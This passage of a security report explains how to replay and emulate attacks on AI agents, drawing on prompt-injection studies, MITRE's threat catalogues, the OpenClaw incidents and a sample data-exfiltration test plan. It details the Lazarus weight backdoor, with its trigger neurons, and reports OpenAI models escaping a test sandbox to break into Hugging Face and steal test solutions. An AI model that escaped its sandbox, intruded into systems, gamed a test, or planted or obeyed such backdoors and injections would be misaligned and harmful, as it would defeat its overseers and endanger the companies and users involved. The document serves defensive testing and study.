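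Human attackers as a group did better still, with at least one person succeeding in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares a single automated run with up to several hundred people. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

But most individual attempts failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about 250 tries on average, which would give a monitor many failed attempts to detect. The competition's rates are noisy because they depend on who took part, and PromptGuard even seemed to raise the success rate for several models.

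### Newer results from 2026

Later studies found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences which did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let an AI attacker see how an agent responded and change its approach. When they counted only the attacker's opening message, before it could adapt, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

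Defences that do not rely on the model's own judgement have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups of a chatbot against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. When a program checked each answer before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Dividing three by 15,000 would suggest an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but that formula does not apply here because it assumes independent attempts, and these came from one attacker building on its own earlier ideas.

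Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The agent used a small open model, and the researchers wrote only one adaptive template by hand, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

The strongest new attack comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents worked in pairs, shared notes and tried up to 320 injections in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target agent made a particular tool call unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The most resistant target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after 320.

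That result required Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker too. When weaker Gemini models were the attacker, the same target resisted them in all or nearly all scenarios. A test with an older, weaker attacker can therefore make a model look almost invulnerable. The swarm also weakens the old claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. But DeepMind switched off its models' usual protections, and most of the requested actions were harmless. A complete product might resist better, particularly if the attacker requested something obviously dangerous.

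*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes a way to find whole regions of inputs that fool an image classifier. The method, called ATLAS, is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, except that a sample audit uses two of the catalogue's technique labels. It estimates which regions of images the classifier gets wrong, queries the classifier at the edges of those regions and inside them, then updates the estimate.

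SignHunter, a rival to ATLAS, succeeded slightly more often against a standard classifier of handwritten digits and found more adversarial images, but those images were tightly clustered. The more varied images from ATLAS can reveal what a model relies on. For example, one classifier mistook stingrays for great white sharks in a set of pictures that all showed open ocean. A varied set should also be more useful for later replays than hundreds of near-copies of a single failure.

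### The case for replay

The critics have shown that a defence can pass every replay and still fail against someone who studies it. Narisetty and colleagues wrote that fixed benchmarks measured "resistance to a known attack set", but people mistook the scores for a measure of resistance to attackers. Replay still has several uses.

The most obvious use of replayed attacks is regression testing, checking that what used to work still does. Companies often change their chatbots' instructions, tools and models, and any change can bring back an old weakness. A company can replay a hundred stored emails overnight after every change. An adaptive search with 800 queries per scenario costs far more, and a competition with prizes is impractical to repeat every week.

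Replay also makes results comparable, because two companies that run the same stored attack under the same conditions at least know that they have faced the same attacker. Kurakin and colleagues report that they could hardly compare their attack with earlier adaptive ones, because most researchers withhold their attacking models or code for fear of misuse. The one open tool they could run broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of their own attack broke 6. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

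Real attackers also reuse old methods, as the phishers in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues did. DeepMind's experiment suggests how much this can help them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, attacking another copy of itself, succeeded in 9% of scenarios with no stored strategies and in 27% with a stock of strategies that had worked before. The stock made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Argon, which could evidently devise its own strategies. Blocking known methods should therefore help a company most against its less capable attackers, who are probably also the most numerous. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

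They also assume a more privileged attacker than most companies will face. In the attacks on detectors, their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn whether the assistant read the message. Assuming such an attacker is sensible for testing whether a defence can fail at all, but is little help in estimating how often intruders will beat it.

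The best argument for replay is that it can test detection and response without a new attack. The team can use any email that triggers a document search to check whether the log records that email. If the updated model ignores the old email, a tester can tell the assistant to make the same search and build the same image address. The defenders then face the same events as if the injection had worked. This doesn't show whether their rules would also recognise a disguised version of the attack.

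Developers can train models and filters on published attacks, so scores on replays of those attacks may improve while new attacks work as well as before. A testing team should therefore keep some of its re-created attacks private and replace them once the developer has seen them.

| Test and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One replay succeeds | This attack can work on this set-up | How often it works |
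| Many independent replays all fail | An upper bound on this attack's success rate | Whether different wording would succeed |
| Replays before and after an update | Whether this attack's success rate changed | Whether the system is safer overall |
| Varied re-creations all fail | Resistance to the variations the team tried | Resistance to someone who studies the defence |
| Replay with a check of the logs | Which steps the defenders blocked, recorded and reported | Whether they would notice a disguised version |
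| An adaptive attack succeeds | An attacker with the same access and budget can beat the defence | Whether real attackers will try, and whether anyone would notice |
| An adaptive attack fails | This attacker found nothing within its budget | Whether a better attacker would |

Designers are often tempted to claim too much when an adaptive attack fails. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, avoided this. It tested its own model with an automated adaptive attacker, but the attacker could not improve because it never received a useful signal about which attempts were getting closer. The paper left these runs out of its robustness results and claimed resistance only to fixed attacks.

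## 2023 to 2026: how threat catalogues came to cover language models and agents

Testers can only replay attacks that have been documented. The main record of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, which MITRE developed from the Threat Matrix of 2020. It now covers chatbots and agents as well as classifiers, but it works better as an index of attacks than as instructions for repeating them.

### How ATLAS grew

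| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The first row comes from MITRE ATLAS's release note for that month, the second from its note for September 2025, and the third from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. By May 2026 the catalogue had 101 techniques. MITRE took almost four years to add 36 techniques and eight months to add the next 35.

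The content of the tactics has changed, although there are about as many as before. In 2021, MITRE imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The current 14 are versions it wrote for AI systems over the next four years. For example, the lateral movement tactic, which dates from October 2025, describes an intruder moving towards model registries, training pipelines and agents.

MITRE added techniques for generative AI in 2023. That October, it also created tactics for privilege escalation and credential access, which matter more once a model can use tools and read files that contain passwords.

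The September 2025 release added the first large set of techniques for agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. MITRE ATLAS lists 15 additions (seven techniques and eight sub-techniques), while Vectra AI counts 14 and dates them to October. Several deal with what an intruder can learn from an agent's configuration, such as which tools it has and what triggers it. Others cover planting text in an agent's memory or using the agent's own tools to send data out.

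The same release renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Tests filed under the old name would no longer have matched an entry, so filing tests by identifier and release is safer.

MITRE (2026) has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases, but old totals circulate for a long time. The AI Era website warns on its ATLAS page that the page's counts come mainly from Vectra AI, not from MITRE's changelog. A reliable total requires counting the entries in MITRE's data file and stating which month's file was used.

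### One entry, field by field

An ATLAS entry is short. This is what MITRE's July 2026 data file contains for one of the newer agent attacks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0010.005, a sub-technique of AML.T0010 (AI Supply Chain Compromise) |
| Name | AI Agent Tool |
| Description | An attacker compromises a tool that an agent uses, and reaches the victim through it |
| Platform | Agentic AI |
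| Maturity | Realized, meaning that a real attacker has used it |
| Dates | Created 30 March 2026, last changed 31 July 2026 |
| References | Five, including a report on a malicious email tool |

The entry has no field for a tactic or for mitigations, so a team has to look those up separately. It also has no field for telemetry.

The description covers three ways of poisoning a tool. Suppose the company with the email assistant installs a calendar tool from a public website. The tool's written description, which the assistant reads, might contain an instruction to send every invitation to an outside address as well. Or the tool's description might be accurate, but hidden code in the tool copies the invitations. Or the tool might work properly for weeks and then return a calendar entry containing malicious instructions.

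A defender would need different records to notice each one. Someone who reads the tool's description before approving it could catch the first. The second would show up as an unexpected network connection if the tool runs on the company's own machines, but the company can't see that connection if the tool runs on the supplier's server. The third would appear only in a log of the tool's replies. These are three implementations of one technique under the definitions used here, and a team that tests one has not tested the other two.

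This entry gives a team only part of what it would need to rebuild the attack on the email tool. The team would know that the attacker used a poisoned MCP server to steal private data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The entry does not give the tool's version, explain how the tool copied the data or describe what a victim's logs recorded. The team has to look for these details in the original report, which the entry references, but they may not be there either.

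Some entries are easier to turn into a test. Of the 77 entries numbered from AML.T0000 to AML.T0044, 16 cross-reference ATT&CK. One of these is searching a machine for sensitive files. Security teams have been testing this for years and can probably reuse those tests.

### What a case study adds

Case studies contain more detail than technique entries. Each one divides an attack into procedure steps and matches them to techniques. Since October 2021, the ATLAS website has also shown those steps on the technique pages.

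The 2019 attack on Cylance's antivirus product shows how much detail disappears between a step and its technique. MITRE's case study has six steps, and three of them correspond closely to entries in the July 2026 file:

| Step | Closest technique | Maturity | What the technique entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Cylance's talks and patent filings | Search Open Technical Databases | Demonstrated | Which documents helped |
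| Added attributes of harmless files to malware by hand | Manual Modification | Realized | Which attributes the researchers added |
| The altered malware passed | Evade AI Model | Realized | That a second model overruled the first |

The entry for Manual Modification describes an attacker who changes the parts of an input that seem to influence the model and keeps trying until something works. This fits the Cylance attack, but it fits a spammer misspelling a word equally well. A team working from the technique alone would end up inventing an attack. The six steps lack the strings and telemetry, but they at least show the team which attack to rebuild.

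### Maturity labels and how to use them

MITRE introduced the maturity labels in the September 2025 release and later added a filter for them to the website. A Feasible technique has worked in research. A Demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and a Realized one has been used in a real attack.

Here is how the 77 entries from AML.T0000 to AML.T0044 divide:

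| Maturity | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 20 | 15 | 35 (45%) |
| Demonstrated | 11 | 19 | 30 (39%) |
| Feasible | 2 | 10 | 12 (16%) |
| Total | 33 | 44 | 77 |

These are the lowest-numbered entries, which include most of the older attacks on classifiers, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the catalogue.

About 61% of the techniques are Realized but only 34% of the sub-techniques, because a broad technique needs only one real incident of any kind. For example, "Craft Adversarial Data" is Realized, but the only Realized sub-technique under it is Manual Modification. The three that involve gradients or automated search are only Demonstrated. This agrees with the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers guess. A team that looked only at the broad technique would conclude instead that criminals calculate adversarial examples.

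"Manipulate AI Model" and its sub-technique of hiding malware in a model file are both rated Realized, while altering a model's weights to change its behaviour is rated only Demonstrated. A company with limited time should therefore check how it handles downloaded model files before it worries about altered weights.

The labels record evidence of use, not difficulty. For example, ATLAS has separate entries for attackers reading journals and attackers reading preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Reading preprints is labelled Demonstrated and reading journals only Feasible, presumably because no case study mentions a journal. The labels also do not show how often attackers use a technique, since a single incident in 2016 counts as much as a hundred last month.

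Even so, the labels are a reasonable way to decide what to test first, after some other questions. For the email assistant, a team might proceed as follows:

1. Drop the techniques that don't apply. ATLAS labels each entry by platform, and "Evade AI Model" is for predictive systems. The assistant is not one, although the mail filter in front of it may be.
2. Drop those that the company can't observe, such as "Acquire Infrastructure", even if they are Realized.
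3. Start with the Realized techniques that remain, such as a poisoned agent tool.
4. Continue with Demonstrated techniques that would do serious damage, such as overloading the service.
5. Add Feasible techniques if they are cheap to test. "Agentic Resource Consumption", in which hidden instructions make an agent waste money on pointless tool calls, takes one planted email and a look at the spending alerts.

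### ATT&CK adds prompt injection

MITRE's two catalogues used to have a fairly clear boundary, with attacks on networks in ATT&CK and attacks on AI in ATLAS. ATT&CK v20, released on 13 October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Presumably the first target AI systems and the second use AI to carry out attacks. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news article, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions.

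This should help, because many security teams plan their work around ATT&CK and may never have opened ATLAS. One malicious email can now also match a technique in both catalogues. A team that uses both can avoid counting the same test twice by recording both identifiers for it.

ATT&CK is more useful than ATLAS for checking detection. The part that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (706 in total) and 703 detection strategies. It also has 1,770 analytics, which describe how to recognise behaviour in particular records, and 106 data components, which are types of telemetry such as process creation or network traffic content. A tester can therefore look up what a defender ought to have seen. Of the components that MITRE revised for v20, application log content is probably the closest match for a chatbot's prompts and tool calls, but it is too broad to give much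 guidance on what to log.

The two catalogues also change at different speeds. In April 2026, ATT&CK v19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Three months later, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, so a team that reports results from both catalogues by tactic has to decide how to combine them.

### NIST's taxonomy and the "SI" draft

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks instead of recording them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the March 2025 edition. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI. For generative AI, it covers supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. It pairs each category with defences and assesses their limits.

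The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access, and knowledge of the model. These details are easy to leave out of an emulation plan. In the attack on the email assistant, the attacker wants private data, can put text where the model will read it, and knows nothing about the model's internals. If the testing team uses the assistant's private instructions to write the test email, it is imitating a better-informed attacker and should say so in the results.

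On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, which would be useful to an emulation library because other documents can use it to refer to a specific attack. But NIST compiled the draft from published research, conversations with experts and its own research, and a library would still have to turn each class of attack into a procedure it can run.

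The draft's abstract refers to "SI systems", meaning AI systems. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, but left the existing legal definitions alone. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". Even NIST's web page for the draft has "artificial intelligence" among its keywords, so it may help to search for US guidance under both terms.

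### Lists of risks and databases of incidents

OWASP has two top-ten lists of risks, one for language-model applications and one for agents. A developer can read the lists in an afternoon, and a team can use them to check that it has not forgotten a whole category. The team can't use them to choose which attack to replay, because a category such as prompt injection covers thousands of different attacks.

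The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports of weaknesses in AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm that AI systems have caused, whether or not anyone attacked them. It covers events such as a self-driving car accidentally hitting a pedestrian, which are no use for emulation because there is no attack to replay. An incident database is a good place to find out that an attack happened, but news reports seldom describe the steps, so someone has to reconstruct them.

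| Catalogue | Unit of record | Evidence required | Updates | Usefulness for replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Technique, and case study in steps | Research is enough, but a label shows whether anyone has gone further | Monthly since 2026 | Best starting point for attacks on models and agents; the team must add commands and telemetry |
| ATT&CK | Technique, with groups, software and campaigns | Mainly reported attacks | Major releases in April and October | Best for the conventional steps, and for what defenders should see |
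| NIST taxonomy | Class of attack | Research literature and expert advice | Editions in 2025 and, in draft, 2026 | Helps specify the attacker's goal, access and knowledge |
| OWASP lists | Category of risk | Contributors' judgement | Occasional editions | Checklist for gaps in scope |
| AVID | Weakness in a model or system | Documented failure | As reports come in | May supply a test input, seldom a whole attack |
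| AI Incident Database | Harmful event | Public report | As reports come in | Source of candidates that need more research |

A plan for the email attack would probably draw on several of these catalogues. ATLAS covers the prompt injection and the misuse of the assistant's tools, and ATT&CK covers the network traffic that carries the data out.

### Gaps, and how quickly MITRE fills them

The creation dates in the ATLAS file show that some attacks got their own entries years after they were published. In 2020, researchers described "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. ATLAS has had a general technique for running up a victim's costs since 2021, but it added the sub-technique that covers sponge examples only in March 2026. Until then, a team that tested the general technique by flooding a model with ordinary requests could have thought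 it had covered the subject. A few requests that each needed a lot of computation might still have got past its limits, and MITRE notes that such requests may be harder to detect than a flood.

In July 2026, MITRE added a technique that targets a template found in some model files. The template arranges the system instructions and the user's message into the text that the model reads, and an attacker who alters it can insert hidden instructions. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a company that checks only whether they match the original would find nothing wrong. MITRE labels the technique Demonstrated.

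Attacks that spread between agents still fit poorly into ATLAS. InjectLab has a tactic for multi-agent exploitation, but none of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 ATLAS file is specific to it. Some ATLAS entries cover related problems. Agentic Resource Consumption includes loops in which an agent keeps delegating work to itself, and according to the description of the lateral movement tactic, agents make valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

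Suppose the email assistant reads a malicious message and passes a summary to a second agent, which pays invoices. If the second agent makes a fraudulent payment, a team could label the first step as prompt injection and the last as a misused tool. The most important step for the defender comes between these two, when the second agent trusts the summary because it came from another agent. Testing each agent separately would miss that step, and a coverage chart with both techniques ticked might miss it too. Until the catalogues list the handover as a technique, teams have to add it to their plans themselves.

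### Who gets an attack into the catalogue

ATLAS depends on people who publish attacks, many of whom are researchers. Of the 77 entries counted above, 42 (55%) are labelled Feasible or Demonstrated, which means MITRE has recorded no use by a real attacker. Even a Realized label doesn't mean that real attackers were behind every example of the technique. Manual Modification is labelled Realized, but researchers carried out the Cylance attack, which is one example of it.

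If catalogues had left out research and listed only attacks on real victims, companies would have had nothing to test while agents were new. The drawback of including research is that researchers choose what to attack. A product they can download is easier to study than a bank's private fraud model, and a demonstration against a famous chatbot attracts more attention than one against an obscure payroll assistant.

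Security companies have a commercial interest as well. Zenity, which helped write the agent techniques, maintains its own matrix of attacks on agents and invites others to contribute to both catalogues. Its employees probably know more than most people about how agents fail, but they are also more likely to look for the kinds of failure its product addresses. This is a reason not to treat the number of entries as a measure of how common such attacks are, though it is no reason to distrust the entries themselves.

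Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. An emptied bank account is easy to notice, but when an adversarial image fools a classifier, the result looks like one of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. An attacker who works out whether a person's record was in a model's training data may send only normal queries. ATLAS labels that technique Feasible, and it may well be rare, but a company attacked this way would have had little chance of finding out. The same problem weakens the evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues took from a database of AI incidents.

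Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it appears. The ATLAS entry on expensive requests cites OWASP's 2025 list as one of its two references, so a risk that appears in both may reflect a single opinion. Before prioritising an attack because several catalogues list it, a team should trace the references to check whether the attack has ever had a victim.

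## 2025 and 2026: from reported incidents to emulation playbooks

MITRE can now add an attack to its catalogue within days of a report, but a team can't run the attack until someone turns the report into ordered steps with a safe target. In February 2026, MITRE did the first part of that work for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. MITRE's Secure AI project has been working on the rest.

### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

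OpenClaw carries out tasks on its user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons that other people publish on a registry called ClawdHub. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on 9 February, six days after the last of the four incidents it covers:

| Date | Way in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control pages that owners had left open to the internet | A researcher read credentials for connected services in the agent's configuration file, then used the chat window to gain full rights inside the agent's container (an isolated space for running software) |
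| 26 January | A skill on ClawdHub with a malicious prompt hidden inside | Researchers showed that the skill could run any code on the user's machine |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | A researcher changed the agent's settings, switched off its requests for confirmation, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer |
| 3 February | A web page with hidden instructions that imitated OpenClaw's own control markers | Researchers made the agent run a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, so that a remote server could send it new commands |

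Researchers carried out all four attacks, so the investigation shows what was possible against OpenClaw but provides little evidence of what criminals were doing with it.

MITRE matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques, published each attack as a case study and combined all four in a single graph. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. MITRE also added seven techniques to ATLAS.

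To set priorities, MITRE recommends starting with the techniques that recur most often and using their maturity labels as a rough guide to how likely they are in practice. Four cases are too few to show which techniques are most common. Several researchers also examined the same new product in the same ten days, so they may have tried the same things. The labels are a weak guide to likelihood because they do not reflect how often a technique is used.

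MITRE's list of defences may be more helpful for deciding what to test. It pairs most of the techniques with mitigations, but the entry for changes to the agent's configuration reads only "Still Under Investigation". This is one of the recurring techniques, and because companies have no recommended way to prevent it, they have more reason to test whether they would detect it.

All four attacks also end with the attacker running code or commands through the agent. A team can therefore begin with very little work, by having the agent run a harmless command that nobody requested and seeing whether the defenders notice. This tests the last stage of all four attacks, while testing the ways in would take four separate set-ups.

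The case from 1 February is probably the easiest to rebuild in full, because the flaw has a public vulnerability number that a team can use to find an affected version and install it on an isolated machine. MITRE's summaries do not describe the telemetry, so the team would have to run the attack once to learn what it looks like in a log.

### What Secure AI has produced

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started Secure AI in 2024 with 16 of its member organisations. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, set out four aims for the following year:

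1. Expand ATLAS with data from real incidents.
2. Share anonymised reports of attacks and failures more quickly.
3. Produce vulnerability reports that others can reproduce, and bring existing model scanners and attack tools together on one platform.
4. Develop structured playbooks for red teaming and emulation.

In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had made most progress on its first aim, adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. For emulation, the project had produced guidance, best practices and structures for playbooks. Its first scenarios covered prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

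The project wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from a text file of tasks. Ansible users also call this file a playbook, so one emulation playbook may contain several Ansible playbooks. The code lets the tester choose which model the chatbot uses. A team could build the same chatbot with two different models and run the same attack on both, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the rest of the system. Automatic set-up should also make the tests easier to maintain than they were with Arsenal, which needed an old version of Linux.

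Cunningham and Dotter wrote that MITRE planned to release the code through the ATLAS pages on GitHub. MITRE does not seem to have announced the release of either the code or the planned CALDERA plugins since. Infosec Conferences' *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D*, a notice for a July 2026 webinar about the latest Secure AI work, mentions neither. For now, most companies will have to write their own plans.

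### An illustrative plan: the assistant that sends mail

The plan below is an invented example for a staff assistant that can search documents and send mail. It uses three ATLAS techniques: indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). The plan should also record the catalogue version, here 2026.07, the July data file from MITRE (2026).

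Before the test, the team creates a test account for an imaginary employee, an outside mailbox that the team controls, and a dummy record that only the test account can open. The record contains a marker, a random string that appears nowhere else. A temporary rule on the mail server lets the test account send messages only to the team's mailbox, so if the assistant picks the wrong recipient, the message isn't delivered. The company's usual filters for outgoing mail stay on so that the test includes them.

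The team also saves the model version, system instructions and tool permissions, and agrees the time of the test with a trusted contact. It then asks the assistant to summarise an ordinary file, to learn what the logs look like when nothing is wrong.

| | Step 1: planted file (AML.T0051.001) | Step 2: tool call (AML.T0053) | Step 3: outgoing mail (AML.T0086) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The assistant can find files in the test folder, and its activity reaches the defenders' logs | The logs show that the assistant read the planted file | The assistant has opened the dummy record, and the team has checked the temporary mail rule |
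| Action | The team plants a file that contains an instruction to the assistant, then asks for a summary of the file as the employee | Following the instruction, the assistant uses its search tool to open the dummy record, which the employee did not ask for | Following the instruction, the assistant mails the marker to the team's outside mailbox |
| Expected telemetry | The upload, the employee's request, the name and text of the file the assistant read, and any filter's verdict | The tool's name, the search terms, the record it returned, and an ID that links the call to the conversation | The call to the mail tool, the recipient, the mail server's entry and any filter's verdict |
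| Possible results | The search misses the file; a filter removes it; the assistant ignores the instruction; the assistant follows it | The assistant lacks permission; it asks the employee first; it opens the record, with or without an alert | The assistant asks the employee first; the mail server blocks the message; the message arrives, with or without an alert |
| Stop rule | Stop if the file appears in a real employee's search results | Stop if the assistant opens any other record, or tries to change or delete anything | Stop if the message contains anything except the marker, or has another recipient |
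| Clean-up | Delete the file and its entry in the search index; clear the assistant's memory | Delete the dummy record and end the session | Save the evidence, delete the messages, close the mailbox, and remove the mail rule and the test account |

The team runs the whole sequence many times. It resets the conversation, the assistant's memory and the test data between runs, and does the rest of the clean-up after the last run.

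An emulation exercise should record a result for every step. If no message arrives, the search may have missed the file, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the mail server may have blocked the message. If the search missed the file by chance, the company has learned nothing about its defences.

If the assistant ignores the planted instruction every time, the tester can ask it directly to open the record and send the marker, much as CISA switched to an "assume breach" test. The team labels these runs "assisted".

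The plan can also test a particular defence. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation recommends human approval, filters on the model, and limits on tool calls that depend on untrusted data to counter theft through an agent's tools. If the company relies on human approval, step 3 should pause for the employee's approval. The tester should check what the request shows, because an employee who sees only "Send summary?" will probably click yes.

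This example has the same weakness as Arsenal's profiles, because it combines documented techniques without reproducing any one incident. To make it strict emulation, the team would choose a published case and reproduce its order of events, the type of content that carried the instruction, and the method used to exfiltrate the data.

### A model with altered weights

A plan built around planted text would miss an attack that changes the model itself. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered several models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that an agent would run a chosen command whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons without retraining the model. The attacker needs write access to the model file before the company deploys it, but no control over the company's software or instructions. Claude Code,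 Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea in February 2026.

Lazarus uses neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer that have almost no effect on ordinary text. A neuron's activation is

a = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the model's internal state, and g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights. The neuron multiplies a third list, d, by a and adds the result to the state from which the model picks its next token (a word or part of a word).

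The attacker chooses g so that g · h is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger phrase is present. Silu gives about 10 at an input of 10, but only about −0.0005 at −10, so the neuron adds almost nothing on ordinary text. The attacker then chooses d to favour one token. Each neuron forces one token of the command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. A command that short can do serious damage because it can download and run a much longer program.

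The researchers' main test command only printed a fixed phrase. After they fitted seven neurons of Nemotron-Terminal-8B to 23 examples, the model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, at 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The researchers measured these rates on recorded sessions, checking whether the model predicted each token of the command when given the correct tokens before it. The rates do not measure how often an agent working freely would complete an attack.

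Ordinary performance tests would probably not expose the change. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 tasks on a command-line benchmark, and each of two altered versions solved 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The alteration does leave unusual patterns in the weights. With help from AI agents, Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for these patterns without needing the original model for comparison. On the test set, it flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 25%. The altered models used for training and testing were all versions of the same three base models, so the detector may do worse on other alterations.

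Even if the measured rates held up, false alarms would be a problem for anyone scanning many models. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have been altered in this way. The detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 970 clean models.

The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect the files directly. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of 114 altered models and only one of 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also 47 altered ones.

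Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft had seen no attackers using the technique. She quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. The comparison helps because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few.

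A company can test its defences against this attack without building a model that has a working backdoor, which somebody might later deploy by mistake. Two harmless substitutes would cover most of what it needs to know:

- To test its checks on incoming models, the team can overwrite a few neurons in a copy of an approved model with random numbers and submit the copy as an update. The copy has no trigger and no hidden command, but a signature check or a comparison with the original should reject it.
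- To test what happens when a bad model gets through, the team can place a small program between the agent and its model in a test environment. When a test phrase appears in a tool's output, the program replaces the model's reply with a command that prints a marker. The team then checks whether the sandbox contained the command, whether anyone had to approve it and whether the logs recorded it.

Testing a scanner designed to recognise Lazarus requires models with real Lazarus edits, since neither substitute would work. The team should keep these models on an isolated machine and limit them to the printing command.

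### Could a team rebuild the July 2026 intrusion?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. According to HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, they were apparently trying to steal the solutions to the test.

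This was mainly an attack that used AI, and most of it was ordinary network intrusion. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, maps it to eight ATT&CK entries and three ATLAS entries. The ATLAS entries still matter to any company that processes datasets from strangers, because the agent got in through a malicious dataset, which made one of Hugging Face's processing machines reveal local files and later run the agent's code. The agent then collected credentials and used them to take control of several internal clusters.

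On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, called it "extremely detailed". Hugging Face's account gives times to the minute and quotes commands, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An animated replay from Hugging Face divides 17,613 actions into nine phases. HiddenLayer added the working files that the agent had left in two public repositories.

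Together, these accounts provide much of what a plan needs:

| Part of a plan | What the accounts provide | What a team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing | Nine phases from 9 to 13 July | A shorter sequence that fits into a test |
| Way in | Both weaknesses in the dataset processing | A test system with similar weaknesses, since Hugging Face has fixed its own |
| Commands | Representative examples, with credentials, machine names and other indicators removed or made generic | Harmless commands for the test system |
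| Tools | 510 files, including source code and four systems for controlling compromised machines | Safe replacements |
| Telemetry | A general account of which security layers raised signals | The log entries and alerts to expect at each step |
| Clean-up | Hugging Face's repairs, such as rebuilt machines and new credentials | A way to undo each step of the test |

This is enough for a plan like MITRE's for APT3, which also relied on guesses for some steps. The team cannot replay the attack exactly. It should read HiddenLayer's files but not run them, because they include working attack code and data stolen from the victim.

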